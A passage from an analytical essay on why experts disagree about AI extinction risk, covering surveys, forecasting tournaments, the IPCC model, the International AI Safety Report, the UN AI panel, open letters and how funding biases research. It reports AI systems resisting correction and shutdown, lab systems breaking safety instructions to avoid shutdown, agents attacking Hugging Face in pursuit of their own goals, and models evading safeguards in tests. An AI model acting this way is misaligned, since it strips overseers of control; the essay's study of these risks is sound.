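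Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are all insiders if the relevant speciality is machine learning. If it is AI safety, LeCun and most professors of machine learning are outsiders. If it is forecasting, all three are outsiders, and the insiders are the superforecasters, who put the risk far lower than most AI researchers do. If it is the behaviour of institutions, hardly any of the famous names are insiders. So someone can dismiss LeCun by defining the subject as AI safety, or Hinton by defining it as forecasting.

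In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to measure how well researchers know each other's technical fields. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and about a tenth were safety researchers. He asked how well they knew eight concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find the same intermediate aims useful, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of it. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about standard machine learning concepts.

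Field also asked respondents whether they agreed with nine statements, and found that the answers clustered into two outlooks. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always switch a misbehaving system off. People who expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation were more likely to want technical researchers to worry about catastrophe. Field grouped the answers rather than the respondents, many of whom held views from both clusters. Forty-three per cent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

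Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the safety literature more than from disagreement with it, but his evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers. Familiarity had almost no relationship with the view that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The causation could also run the other way, because worried people have more reason to read about safety. Field also gave respondents a short passage on AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell or one of two other authors, and their opinions moved little more than those of a group who read an ordinary magazine article, though five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing a literature. The abstract also overstates how unfamiliar respondents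 were. It says that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

### The argument for catastrophe and the replies to it

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, distinguish two routes to extinction. In one, people use AI to do something terrible, such as designing a pathogen deadlier and more contagious than any in nature. The other, which the literature discusses more, begins with an AI system whose goals conflict with human interests. The argument for this second route has several steps.

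1. People can't specify exactly what they want. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and then could not eat.
2. Whatever goal the system has, it will find it useful to survive, gather resources and keep its goal unchanged.
3. A system able to improve its own design could become far more capable than people in a short time.
4. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it will resist.
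5. Because it is better than they are at planning and persuasion, it will win.

Yampolskiy makes a more pessimistic version of the argument, comparing a permanent guarantee of safety to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that people would have to write the most complex software ever made and keep it free of errors for a century or more while it modified itself, and that a single failure could leave no chance to recover. He concludes that nobody can guarantee safety forever. That doesn't show that disaster is nearly certain, since people live with many dangers that nobody can guarantee against.

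LeCun disputes the third and fifth steps. He expects capabilities to arrive gradually, giving engineers time to fix faults as they appear, and breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for any single actor to gain a decisive lead. He also thinks people will have their own AI assistants, at least as clever as any hostile system, which will screen out attempts at manipulation much as a spam filter does. Other optimists dispute the second step, arguing that animals want to survive because evolution gave them that drive, and that AI, being designed, will lack it. The reply is that instrumental convergence doesn't depend on evolution, since a machine with no fear of death would still need to keep running to finish its task.

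The most popular objection is that people can stop a catastrophe before it happens. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof Doomsday Computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly everything, would depend on humans for energy, chips and data centres until the whole economy ran without people, so it would have reason to preserve us and we would have many chances to reconsider. Swoboda and colleagues answer that such a system could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people and obtain resources without their consent. That is a good answer to someone who relies on switching off a superintelligence once it exists, but a much weaker one to LeCun, who denies that one would appear before people had learned to control its predecessors.

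Two further arguments concern priorities, and someone could accept both and still think the risk is large. The first is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that it has done so, noting that Californian and federal measures on deepfakes and bias appeared while the extinction debate was at its height. The second is that disasters would come from human recklessness, so governments should work on that and ignore scenarios of AI takeover. They reply that knowing which reckless acts matter most requires studying those scenarios. Their assessment is careful, but it doesn't come from a neutral source, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023.

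The sceptics' strongest point may be that nothing like this has happened before, and long arguments about the future usually go wrong somewhere. If an argument has five independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 33 per cent chance of being right. The worried side replies that the same arithmetic can apply to survival, which also requires many things to go right. The two sides disagree about which outcome is the default, and so about which of them has to defend the long argument.

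### Where the two sides part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, measured how much of the dispute concerns each kind of claim. They used language models to extract guests' arguments about AI from the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which scientists and technology executives give long interviews. Two models did this independently, and a third reconciled their results. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had any reservation about 196 of them. The models then formed 9,182 pairs, each matching an optimistic argument about existential risk with a pessimistic one, and identified the claims on which the two arguments contradicted each other.

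Koçak and colleagues separated independent disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled another one. Of the independent disagreements, 40 per cent were about cause and effect, 26 per cent were about forecasts, 19 per cent were about present facts and 11 per cent were about values. Facts made up a larger share, 39 per cent, of what the speakers said. The researchers also compared LeCun and Yampolskiy directly. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now, but they disagree on whether AI will advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

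The pairs all come from 193 conclusions by guests whom one host chose, so there is less evidence than the number of pairs suggests. The pattern held when the researchers allowed for this repetition in their margins of error. It also matches what the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, had found using a quite different method.

### Two attempts to argue it out

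If the disagreement is mostly about causes and forecasts, discussion between well-informed people ought to reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute first tested this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For four months, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, made predictions and tried to persuade each other, with prizes for persuasive arguments. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. Few people changed their minds, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

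The tournament also shows why LeCun's comparison with nuclear war needs care. According to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, at 4 per cent for nuclear weapons and about 2 per cent for AI. But they thought AI was roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. A person can therefore think an AI catastrophe less likely than a nuclear one and still regard AI as the greater threat to human survival.

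The tournament's sample was not neutral, since about 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, against 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Participants also complained about the format, largely written comments between strangers who replied a week later or not at all. So in the spring of 2023 the institute ran a more intensive project with people who disagreed strongly. Eleven "concerned" participants, all specialists, were recommended by the funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in effective altruism. Nine superforecasters and two specialists formed the sceptical group. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours over eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

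| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the discussions | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after the discussions | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

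These figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The discussions caused little of the small convergence that occurred. According to the full report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention after the release of GPT-4 that March.

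The strict definition of existential catastrophe required extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years with fewer than a million people alive or almost no economy. A future in which AI ruled over a comfortable human population would not count. When the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a halving of the population or widespread misery, the groups' estimates came within ten percentage points of each other. The sceptics mostly expected very powerful AI this century, but they doubted that it would wipe people out soon after arriving.

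### Which evidence would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would shift their estimates the most. One of the best for both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, or a similar body would find a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments, said they would treat such a demonstration as evidence. If nobody found such a model by 2030, the concerned group would worry less.

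Even so, the researchers calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. They use an example to explain why the shift is so small. A sceptic puts the risk at 1 per cent and sees a 20 per cent chance of an alarming discovery. The sceptic's estimate would rise to about 3.4 per cent if the discovery happened and fall to 0.4 per cent if it didn't. Weighted by their likelihood, the two estimates must average the present 1 per cent, so a person who starts near zero can expect only small changes unless the news is extraordinary.

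The groups also wanted to know different things. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about progress in making AI systems do what people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Progress in general capabilities, the subject of most public argument about AI, changed neither group's views much. Whether a participant's own peers would change their minds was a better predictor of whether the participant would.

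The two groups approached these questions from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others, such as the large mammals of most continents. Concerned participants also gave more weight to arguments with many steps. Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern among podcast guests, with pessimists using slightly more premises per conclusion than optimists (5.9 against 5.5). One reader of the institute's summary suggested that this difference comes from the position people are defending, not their temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why, while a sceptic can point to the past.

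Nobody has yet shown that either starting point produces better forecasts of the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses the first 38 questions from the 2022 tournament to be resolved. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 per cent. This happened in July 2025. But across all subjects, including energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. Participants who made good short-term forecasts were no more or less worried about the end of the century than those who made bad ones.

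### What the events of 2026 changed

The year's advances in AI have weakened one common reason for calm. In Field's survey, 42 per cent of respondents agreed that AI scientists able to outperform humans are too far away to be worth worrying about. By September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, AI systems were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades and helping to design new viruses. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament said that if AI matched human abilities by 2070, they would more than quadruple their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100, to at least 1.5 per cent, still half the specialists' figure. Faster progress matters less to sceptics who already expected powerful AI this century, because their doubts are about what happens after it arrives.

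The July attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents were pursuing a goal that people had set them, bears more directly on the dispute. Worried researchers can cite it as a real example of the second step of their argument. It is also closer to the real-world demonstration that the sceptical forecasters had asked for than anything available when they met. However, it does not meet the conditions of the question they agreed on, which requires a system that can replicate itself and evade shutdown.

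The same event is also consistent with the optimists' view. People discovered the attack, and OpenAI promised to strengthen its monitoring and paused some training. The newspaper reports that optimists compare AI to nuclear power, hackers and the Y2K bug, where people solved the problems as they emerged. LeCun makes the same argument when he claims that countermeasures follow breakthroughs. But the event doesn't answer Yampolskiy's objection, because recovering from one incident can't show what would happen in an incident that allows no recovery.

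Public statements since then have mostly come from people who were already worried. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of racing to build systems they can't fully control. Hubinger gave his estimate in support. That same week, Scribner still listed LeCun among the sceptics. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had a well-known change of mind earlier. In 2016 he suggested that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of an existential threat, though from people misusing AI rather than from a superintelligence.

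If growing attention from policymakers lowered the concerned participants' estimates in 2023, the laws and training pauses of 2026 could lower some estimates too. When people act on a warning, they reduce the risk, so a researcher's falling estimate doesn't show that the earlier one was exaggerated.

### Does disagreement about causes show good faith?

Koçak and colleagues find that the two sides disagree about causes and forecasts more than about values, but this does not show that the doubters are sincere rather than manufacturing doubt. The cigarette companies also disputed a cause, and the Marshall Institute's 1989 report on the sun combined a cause with a forecast. The same method would class both campaigns as disputes about causes and predictions, so that classification cannot show whether anyone was lying. Koçak and colleagues do not claim that it can. They assume that speakers mean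 to be coherent, not that they are honest, and they warn that the reasons people give in public may differ from the ones that persuaded them.

The 2023 collaboration is better evidence of sincerity. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the question, could summarise their opponents' case well, and remained anonymous in the report, so they had no public to mislead. Several did not think a low estimate justified inaction. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity. Informed people can therefore doubt the worst forecasts without opposing regulation. Most of the sceptics, though, were professional-standard forecasters without a career in AI. Their honesty, like that of the concerned volunteers, doesn't show that AI executives are sincere when they publicly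 doubt the risk or warn about their own products.

Sincere people can also reason badly. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that four months of paid persuasion moved neither side of the 2022 tournament. They thought this would be odd if the participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less odd if they were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions too far in the future for anyone to show they were wrong. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the far future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

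## Assessment reports and open letters as statements of agreement

Governments that want to know what climate scientists agree on usually read the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rather than surveys. Hundreds of researchers work on these reports and settle on a joint account of what their field knows. Since 2023, governments and researchers have tried to produce something similar for AI, while others have published short statements and collected signatures. Reports and signed statements can both look like agreement among experts, but they are produced differently and support different conclusions.

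### How the IPCC settles on a text

Proposals about AI usually take as their model the procedure of the IPCC, which the United Nations set up in 1988. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes this procedure and borrows from it. Governments and organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of experts selects them by expertise while balancing region, discipline, institution and gender. The authors divide into three working groups, on the physical science of warming, its effects and ways of limiting it. They assess published work rather than doing new research for the report, and send their drafts out for several rounds of review. The 2021 volume on physical science had 234 authors, who received about 78,000 comments.

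IPCC authors argue until they find wording they can all accept, rather than voting. Where the evidence is uncertain, they use fixed terms. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 and "extremely likely" at least 95. A separate confidence scale combines the strength of the evidence with the degree of agreement about it. Readers can therefore follow a claim from one report to the next. In 1995 the authors wrote that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. In 2001 they thought it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. In 2007 they thought it very likely that human emissions had done so, and in 2013 extremely likely that human influence was the dominant cause. By 2021 they called the human role unequivocal.

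Governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line. They can press for changes, but the scientists can veto any that misrepresent the findings. A minister will find it awkward to dismiss a summary that the ministry's own delegates approved. But opponents can also attack this step. In 1996 Seitz, of the Marshall Institute, accused IPCC authors in the Wall Street Journal of altering a chapter after the participating scientists had accepted it. Ben Santer, the chapter's lead author, had made the changes in response to review comments, as the procedure required.

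Bommasani acknowledges that seeking agreement has a drawback. Authors agree most easily on expected outcomes that they can express in numbers, so they may leave out or play down extreme outcomes, which are what the AI dispute is about.

### The International AI Safety Report

The nearest AI equivalent is a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, commissioned at the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio led the 96 experts who produced the first edition, published in January 2025, with advisers nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. Bommasani calls it the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy, though he helped write it.

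The contributors come from different sides of the dispute. They include Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly. Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer the 2023 AI Impacts survey because he objected to its questions, also contributed.

They managed to write a joint report by agreeing about present AI and recording their disagreement about future AI. The 2025 edition reported a broad consensus that existing general-purpose AI lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, meaning AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. Experts disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some gave it a modest probability but thought the stakes high enough to justify attention. Experts also agreed to some extent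 on method. Bommasani's example is that they should judge the danger of openly released models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk the models add to what people could already do without them, even though they disagree on how large that risk is.

Bengio again led the 2026 edition, which appeared in February and involved more than 100 experts. The report still concluded that current systems couldn't cause an irrecoverable loss of control. It added that the systems were improving at relevant skills, such as working for long periods without help, and that experts remained divided on how likely such a loss was. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) reports that, at a public session that month, Bengio acknowledged deep uncertainty and named the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a key emerging risk, since they can use credentials and the internet with less human oversight.

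The writers have more freedom than IPCC authors. No government approves their text line by line, and they may cite work that has not been peer reviewed if they judge it good enough. That helps them keep up with a fast-moving field, but it makes the report's quality depend more on their judgement. Bommasani argues that they are collecting evidence and noting agreement where it already exists, rather than trying to produce agreement as the IPCC does. This makes the report more useful for judging how much consensus there is on catastrophic AI risk, because a group that included both Hinton and Narayanan could have reported a shared estimate of the danger and instead reported a split.

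### The UN's panel

The United Nations now has a body that looks more like the IPCC. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay and the United States voting against. The members serve for three years in a personal capacity and were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The American representative called the panel and its associated forum a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

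The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July, about three months after its first meeting. Its mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement. The members describe the report as a broad consensus, though nobody has to endorse every point. They agree that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. They also write that the gap between what AI can do and how well its risks are managed "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

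The word "may" does not specify a probability. In the chapter on economics, the members present forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of less than 1 per cent over ten years to a roughly tenfold rise in output if machines take over nearly all work. The chapter on security has no comparable range for loss of control. The report shows that panel members regard control as an unsolved problem, but not how many of them expect a disaster. The Assembly also barred the panel from considering military uses of AI, so its assessment omits some of the ways people could deliberately cause a catastrophe.

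When the Assembly appointed the members, the British representative urged them to agree on and publish rules for handling differences of opinion. In its account of how it wrote the report, the panel mentions a three-day meeting and more than 60 online ones, but it sets out no such rules and leaves wider consultation with outside experts until later. No government reviews or approves the panel's findings. Officials therefore can't soften them, but they also haven't committed themselves to the wording the way they do when they approve an IPCC summary.

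The panel's first thematic brief, released on 21 September 2026, deals with the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition is easier to meet than the one in the International AI Safety Report. People did stop the agents, so the incident was not an irreversible loss of control, but it is much easier to argue that nobody was reliably directing or constraining them. Someone who quotes both bodies on "loss of control" could therefore give the impression of growing agreement about a catastrophe when the definition has changed. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

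Some specialists object to the panel's framing of the incident. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical failure of the model, and they criticise its lack of openness. The panel partly answers them in its announcement by naming neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson of the attack. But it calls the agents' adoption of their own goals the graver concern, and the critics reject that ranking. Neither side disputes that the attack happened or that it was serious, but they disagree about what caused it and who should be held responsible.

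The panel's members differ in tone. On the day of the brief, Joëlle Barral, a member who is also an executive at Google DeepMind, told reporters that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, distinguished what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the latter. Barral's employer is one of the companies whose products the panel assesses. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleges a different conflict of interest, that the panel has close links to donors who financed the AI companies. The panel lists its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

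The two AI bodies also overlap, so their conclusions aren't two independent findings. At least five of the UN panel's 40 members, including Bengio, contributed to the 2025 International AI Safety Report. The report also lists as a contributor Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat.

### A proposal for the field's main conference

Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, published his proposal in October 2025. He wrote it before the UN panel existed, when he thought there was no proper mechanism anywhere for forming consensus on AI policy. He wants the NeurIPS conference to provide one. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, from many countries and branches of the field, so he expects researchers to accept its conclusions as their own and policymakers to trust them. He suggests starting cheaply, with a standing working group, a special track for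 papers, and debates with surveys before and after to see whether anyone changed their mind. He admits that the conference depends heavily on money from the AI industry, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those it already uses for reviewing papers could manage this.

Bommasani's paper considers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much about fundamental questions to reach a consensus. Some expect AI to replace human labour entirely by 2027, while others expect it to be an important but ordinary technology. Bommasani gives three replies. Climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before the IPCC's sustained effort brought them together. People who disagree on the large question can still agree on useful smaller ones, such as the need for better ways to measure what AI systems do. They can also agree on what is uncertain and how to find out.

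The second and third replies are convincing for the two topics he picks: which tests of AI models are reliable enough for a law to depend on, and whether a law should apply to models above a certain amount of computing power, such as the 10<sup>26</sup> operations used in an order by the Biden administration. He deliberately leaves out broader questions, such as whether governments should regulate AI now. His climate example is weaker support for a consensus on catastrophe. IPCC authors became more confident partly because the planet kept warming and evidence accumulated, which discussion could not have replaced. The sceptics and worried forecasters who debated for eight weeks in 2023 ended almost as far apart as they began.

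### What a signature shows

The best-known joint statement on AI risk is a 22-word sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and several hundred others. The sentence gives no estimate of the risk and proposes no policy, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent could both honestly sign it. A committee would need months to get that many people to accept a full report, and their differences would show in the report.

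Sceptics have collected signatures too. In July 2023 more than 1,300 people signed a letter from BCS, the British professional body for computing, that called AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. That October Yann LeCun and many others signed a statement organised by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which defended openly released AI models and rejected the view that only tight control can make AI safe. The BCS letter attracted more names than the extinction statement had at its launch, but that doesn't show that more experts were calm than alarmed, because the organisers asked different people to sign different statements.

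An open letter records only the people who agree with it, and nobody knows how many others saw it and decided not to sign. If a thousand of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its 2024 survey signed a letter, they would be about 5 per cent of those invited, and the rest might agree with it, reject it or never have heard of it. A survey with a low response rate has a similar weakness, but it at least records answers from people on both sides.

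Signatures show that a view is respectable. Hinton's and Bengio's signatures on a warning show that some serious researchers take the danger seriously, and LeCun's signature does the same for the opposing view. A few eminent names are enough to show this, and adding another thousand changes little. But the Marshall Institute's founders were eminent too, so a list of distinguished signatories could come from an evenly divided field or from one in which nearly everybody disagrees with them.

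Two recent documents differ from the usual open letter. "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter, was signed by employees of AI companies, a group of known size, so someone could in principle work out what share signed. That share would still be hard to interpret, because signing may harm an employee's career, and those who didn't sign may have been cautious or may have disagreed. In September 2026, 22 authors published a joint paper on an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in ability as AI systems help to build their successors. Co-authors commit themselves to an argument that others can check, which is more than signing a one-sentence statement requires. But they also choose one another, and Bommasani treats such joint papers as progress towards consensus within small coalitions, not as a substitute for a process open to the whole field.

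The Oregon Petition shows how misleading a list of names can be. Arthur Robinson, a biochemist who ran a small private institute in Oregon, began circulating it in 1998 to persuade the United States to reject the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty on greenhouse gas emissions agreed the previous year. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote the covering letter. It came with an article laid out like a paper from the academy's journal, and the academy publicly disowned it. The organisers eventually claimed more than 31,000 signatures, of which their own breakdown lists 39 under climatology. Anyone with a university degree in a scientific subject could sign, and the United States had millions of such people.

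## How funding can bias research without false results

A funder can sway opinion without a trick like the Oregon Petition's imitation of an academy paper. ExxonMobil's money did not create the Marshall Institute's opinion on climate, but it may have helped people who already held that opinion publish more and be heard more often. Philosophers of science have described several ways money can mislead the public even when every researcher is honest and every published result is correct. Their work is relevant to the third feature of the pattern, money from interests that regulation would hurt, when that money pays for research rather than elections or lobbying.

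### Publicising only the convenient studies

In 1954 the Tobacco Industry Research Committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed findings favourable to cigarettes and questioned the rest. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, call this technique selective sharing. The funder publicises only those genuine findings by independent scientists that suit it. They used a computer model to test whether this could mislead people who reason well.

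In the model, scientists compare an established treatment, known to work half the time, with a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that the new treatment is better. In each round, those who think it probably is better try it on a fixed number of patients, while the others use the old treatment, which gives them no new evidence. The scientists then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to revise their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. Policymakers start out doubtful about the new treatment, run no trials and learn from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees all the results and passes on to the policymakers only those that make the new treatment look worse.

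Suppose the new treatment works 60 per cent of the time. A scientist who tries it on ten patients should see about six recoveries, but will often see fewer by chance. The chance of four or fewer recoveries is 16.6 per cent, so about one honest study in six makes the better treatment look worse than the old one.

Everyone in the model assumes that the treatment works either 60 or 40 per cent of the time and wants to know which. Each recovery is 1.5 times as likely if the true rate is 60 per cent, and each failure is 1.5 times as likely if it is 40 per cent. A study with four recoveries and six failures has two more failures than recoveries, so it divides the odds in the treatment's favour by 1.5 squared, or 2.25. An undecided policymaker's confidence that the treatment is better falls from 50 to 31 per cent after one such study and to 8 per cent after three, even though every result was real.

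Suppose 20 scientists each test the treatment on ten patients in every round. On average, about three of their studies will be misleading, and those three will contain about nine more failures than recoveries. The average study, misleading ones included, contains two more recoveries than failures. A policymaker who gets all the misleading studies from the propagandist must therefore hear directly from five scientists to offset them. With 40 scientists the number rises to ten, because a larger community produces more misleading studies for the propagandist to collect. Weatherall and colleagues also found in their simulations that enlarging the community often made policymakers' beliefs worse if they kept listening to the same number of scientists.

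Larger studies leave the propagandist with much less to publicise. The table shows 1,000 patients divided into studies of different sizes, again with a true success rate of 60 per cent.

| Patients per study | Number of studies | Share that make the treatment look worse | Average number of misleading studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| 10 | 100 | 16.6% | 17 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.7% | 0.2 |
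| 1,000 | 1 | almost 0% | almost 0 |

Someone who publicised only the 400 failures among the one-patient studies could suggest that the new treatment never works. Ten studies of 100 patients each have only about a 16 per cent chance of producing at least one misleading result. Larger studies help less when the real difference is small. If the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, about 38 per cent of 100-patient studies would still favour the old treatment.

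A company can also run its own studies and publish only the favorable ones, which Weatherall and colleagues call biased production. For the same reason, it does best to split its budget into many tiny studies. They conclude that selective sharing is often the better strategy, because it costs less and the public can't dismiss the research as the company's own.

The policymakers in the model take every study at face value. A real policymaker who knew that a lobbyist had picked the studies would discount them, and Weatherall and colleagues suggest that future work should look for good ways to do this. They accept that a model alone can't establish how the tobacco campaign succeeded, but argue that the model and the historical record together give strong reasons to think it worked this way.

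They also modelled a journalist who reports one result on each side in every round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything or chose results at random. If the model is right, the Marshall Institute gained that delay by demanding equal time. Equal time need not mislead the public about AI in the same way, because the distortion comes from presenting lopsided evidence as balanced, and AI researchers are split about evenly on whether the risk reaches 10 per cent.

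### Selecting from AI tests and incidents

Nobody can run repeated trials of human extinction, so a funder has no set of past results to choose from. Surveys and forecasts are the nearest substitute. Campaigners can quote either the AI Impacts surveys or the superforecasters, but the figures differ mainly because the organisers asked different people different questions, so larger samples wouldn't remove the difference.

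Tests of AI models are much more like drug trials. Evaluators run a model many times on a task and count how often it does something dangerous. If a model tries to evade its safeguards in 1 per cent of runs, a test of 100 runs has a 37 per cent chance of never catching it. A developer who ran three such tests would probably have at least one clean result to publish. About 63 per cent of tests would include at least one alarming run, which a campaigner could publicise without mentioning the uneventful runs. With 1,000 runs, the chance of a clean result falls to about 1 in 23,000, but a campaigner could still quote a single alarming run, so readers also need to know how many runs there were.

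Incident reports are harder to interpret because they usually lack that total. A report that an AI agent deleted a company's files doesn't include how many agents did similar work without trouble. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists safety incident reports and logs of users' conversations among the data that only AI companies can see. A developer could therefore release only its reassuring records, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. Outsiders who collect only failures have the opposite bias.

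Developers may not be sharing results selectively, even though the data would allow it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) gives innocent or commercial reasons why a company might leave safety research unpublished, such as avoiding the work of writing a paper or not wanting to help competitors. Whatever the reason, unpublished work can leave outsiders with a distorted picture. Drug Discovery News reports a proposal to require the publication of all drug trial results, positive or negative. A similar rule for AI tests would make selective sharing much easier to detect.

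### Paying people who already agree

A funder can also influence a field by choosing whom to support. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with drugs that doctors once prescribed for irregular heartbeats because they believed a steadier heartbeat would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs might be dangerous, and his group judged them by whether patients survived. Another cardiologist, Joel Morganroth, judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, a test that took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less.

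Drug companies funded researchers like Morganroth. He published prolifically, and the companies arranged for him to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate such drugs. His measure gradually became the standard one, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death, and by one estimate they killed tens of thousands of people or more. Holman and Bruner found that Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after the companies began to pay him. Roger Winkle had also been enthusiastic about the drugs, but when he noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, companies cancelled his contracts.

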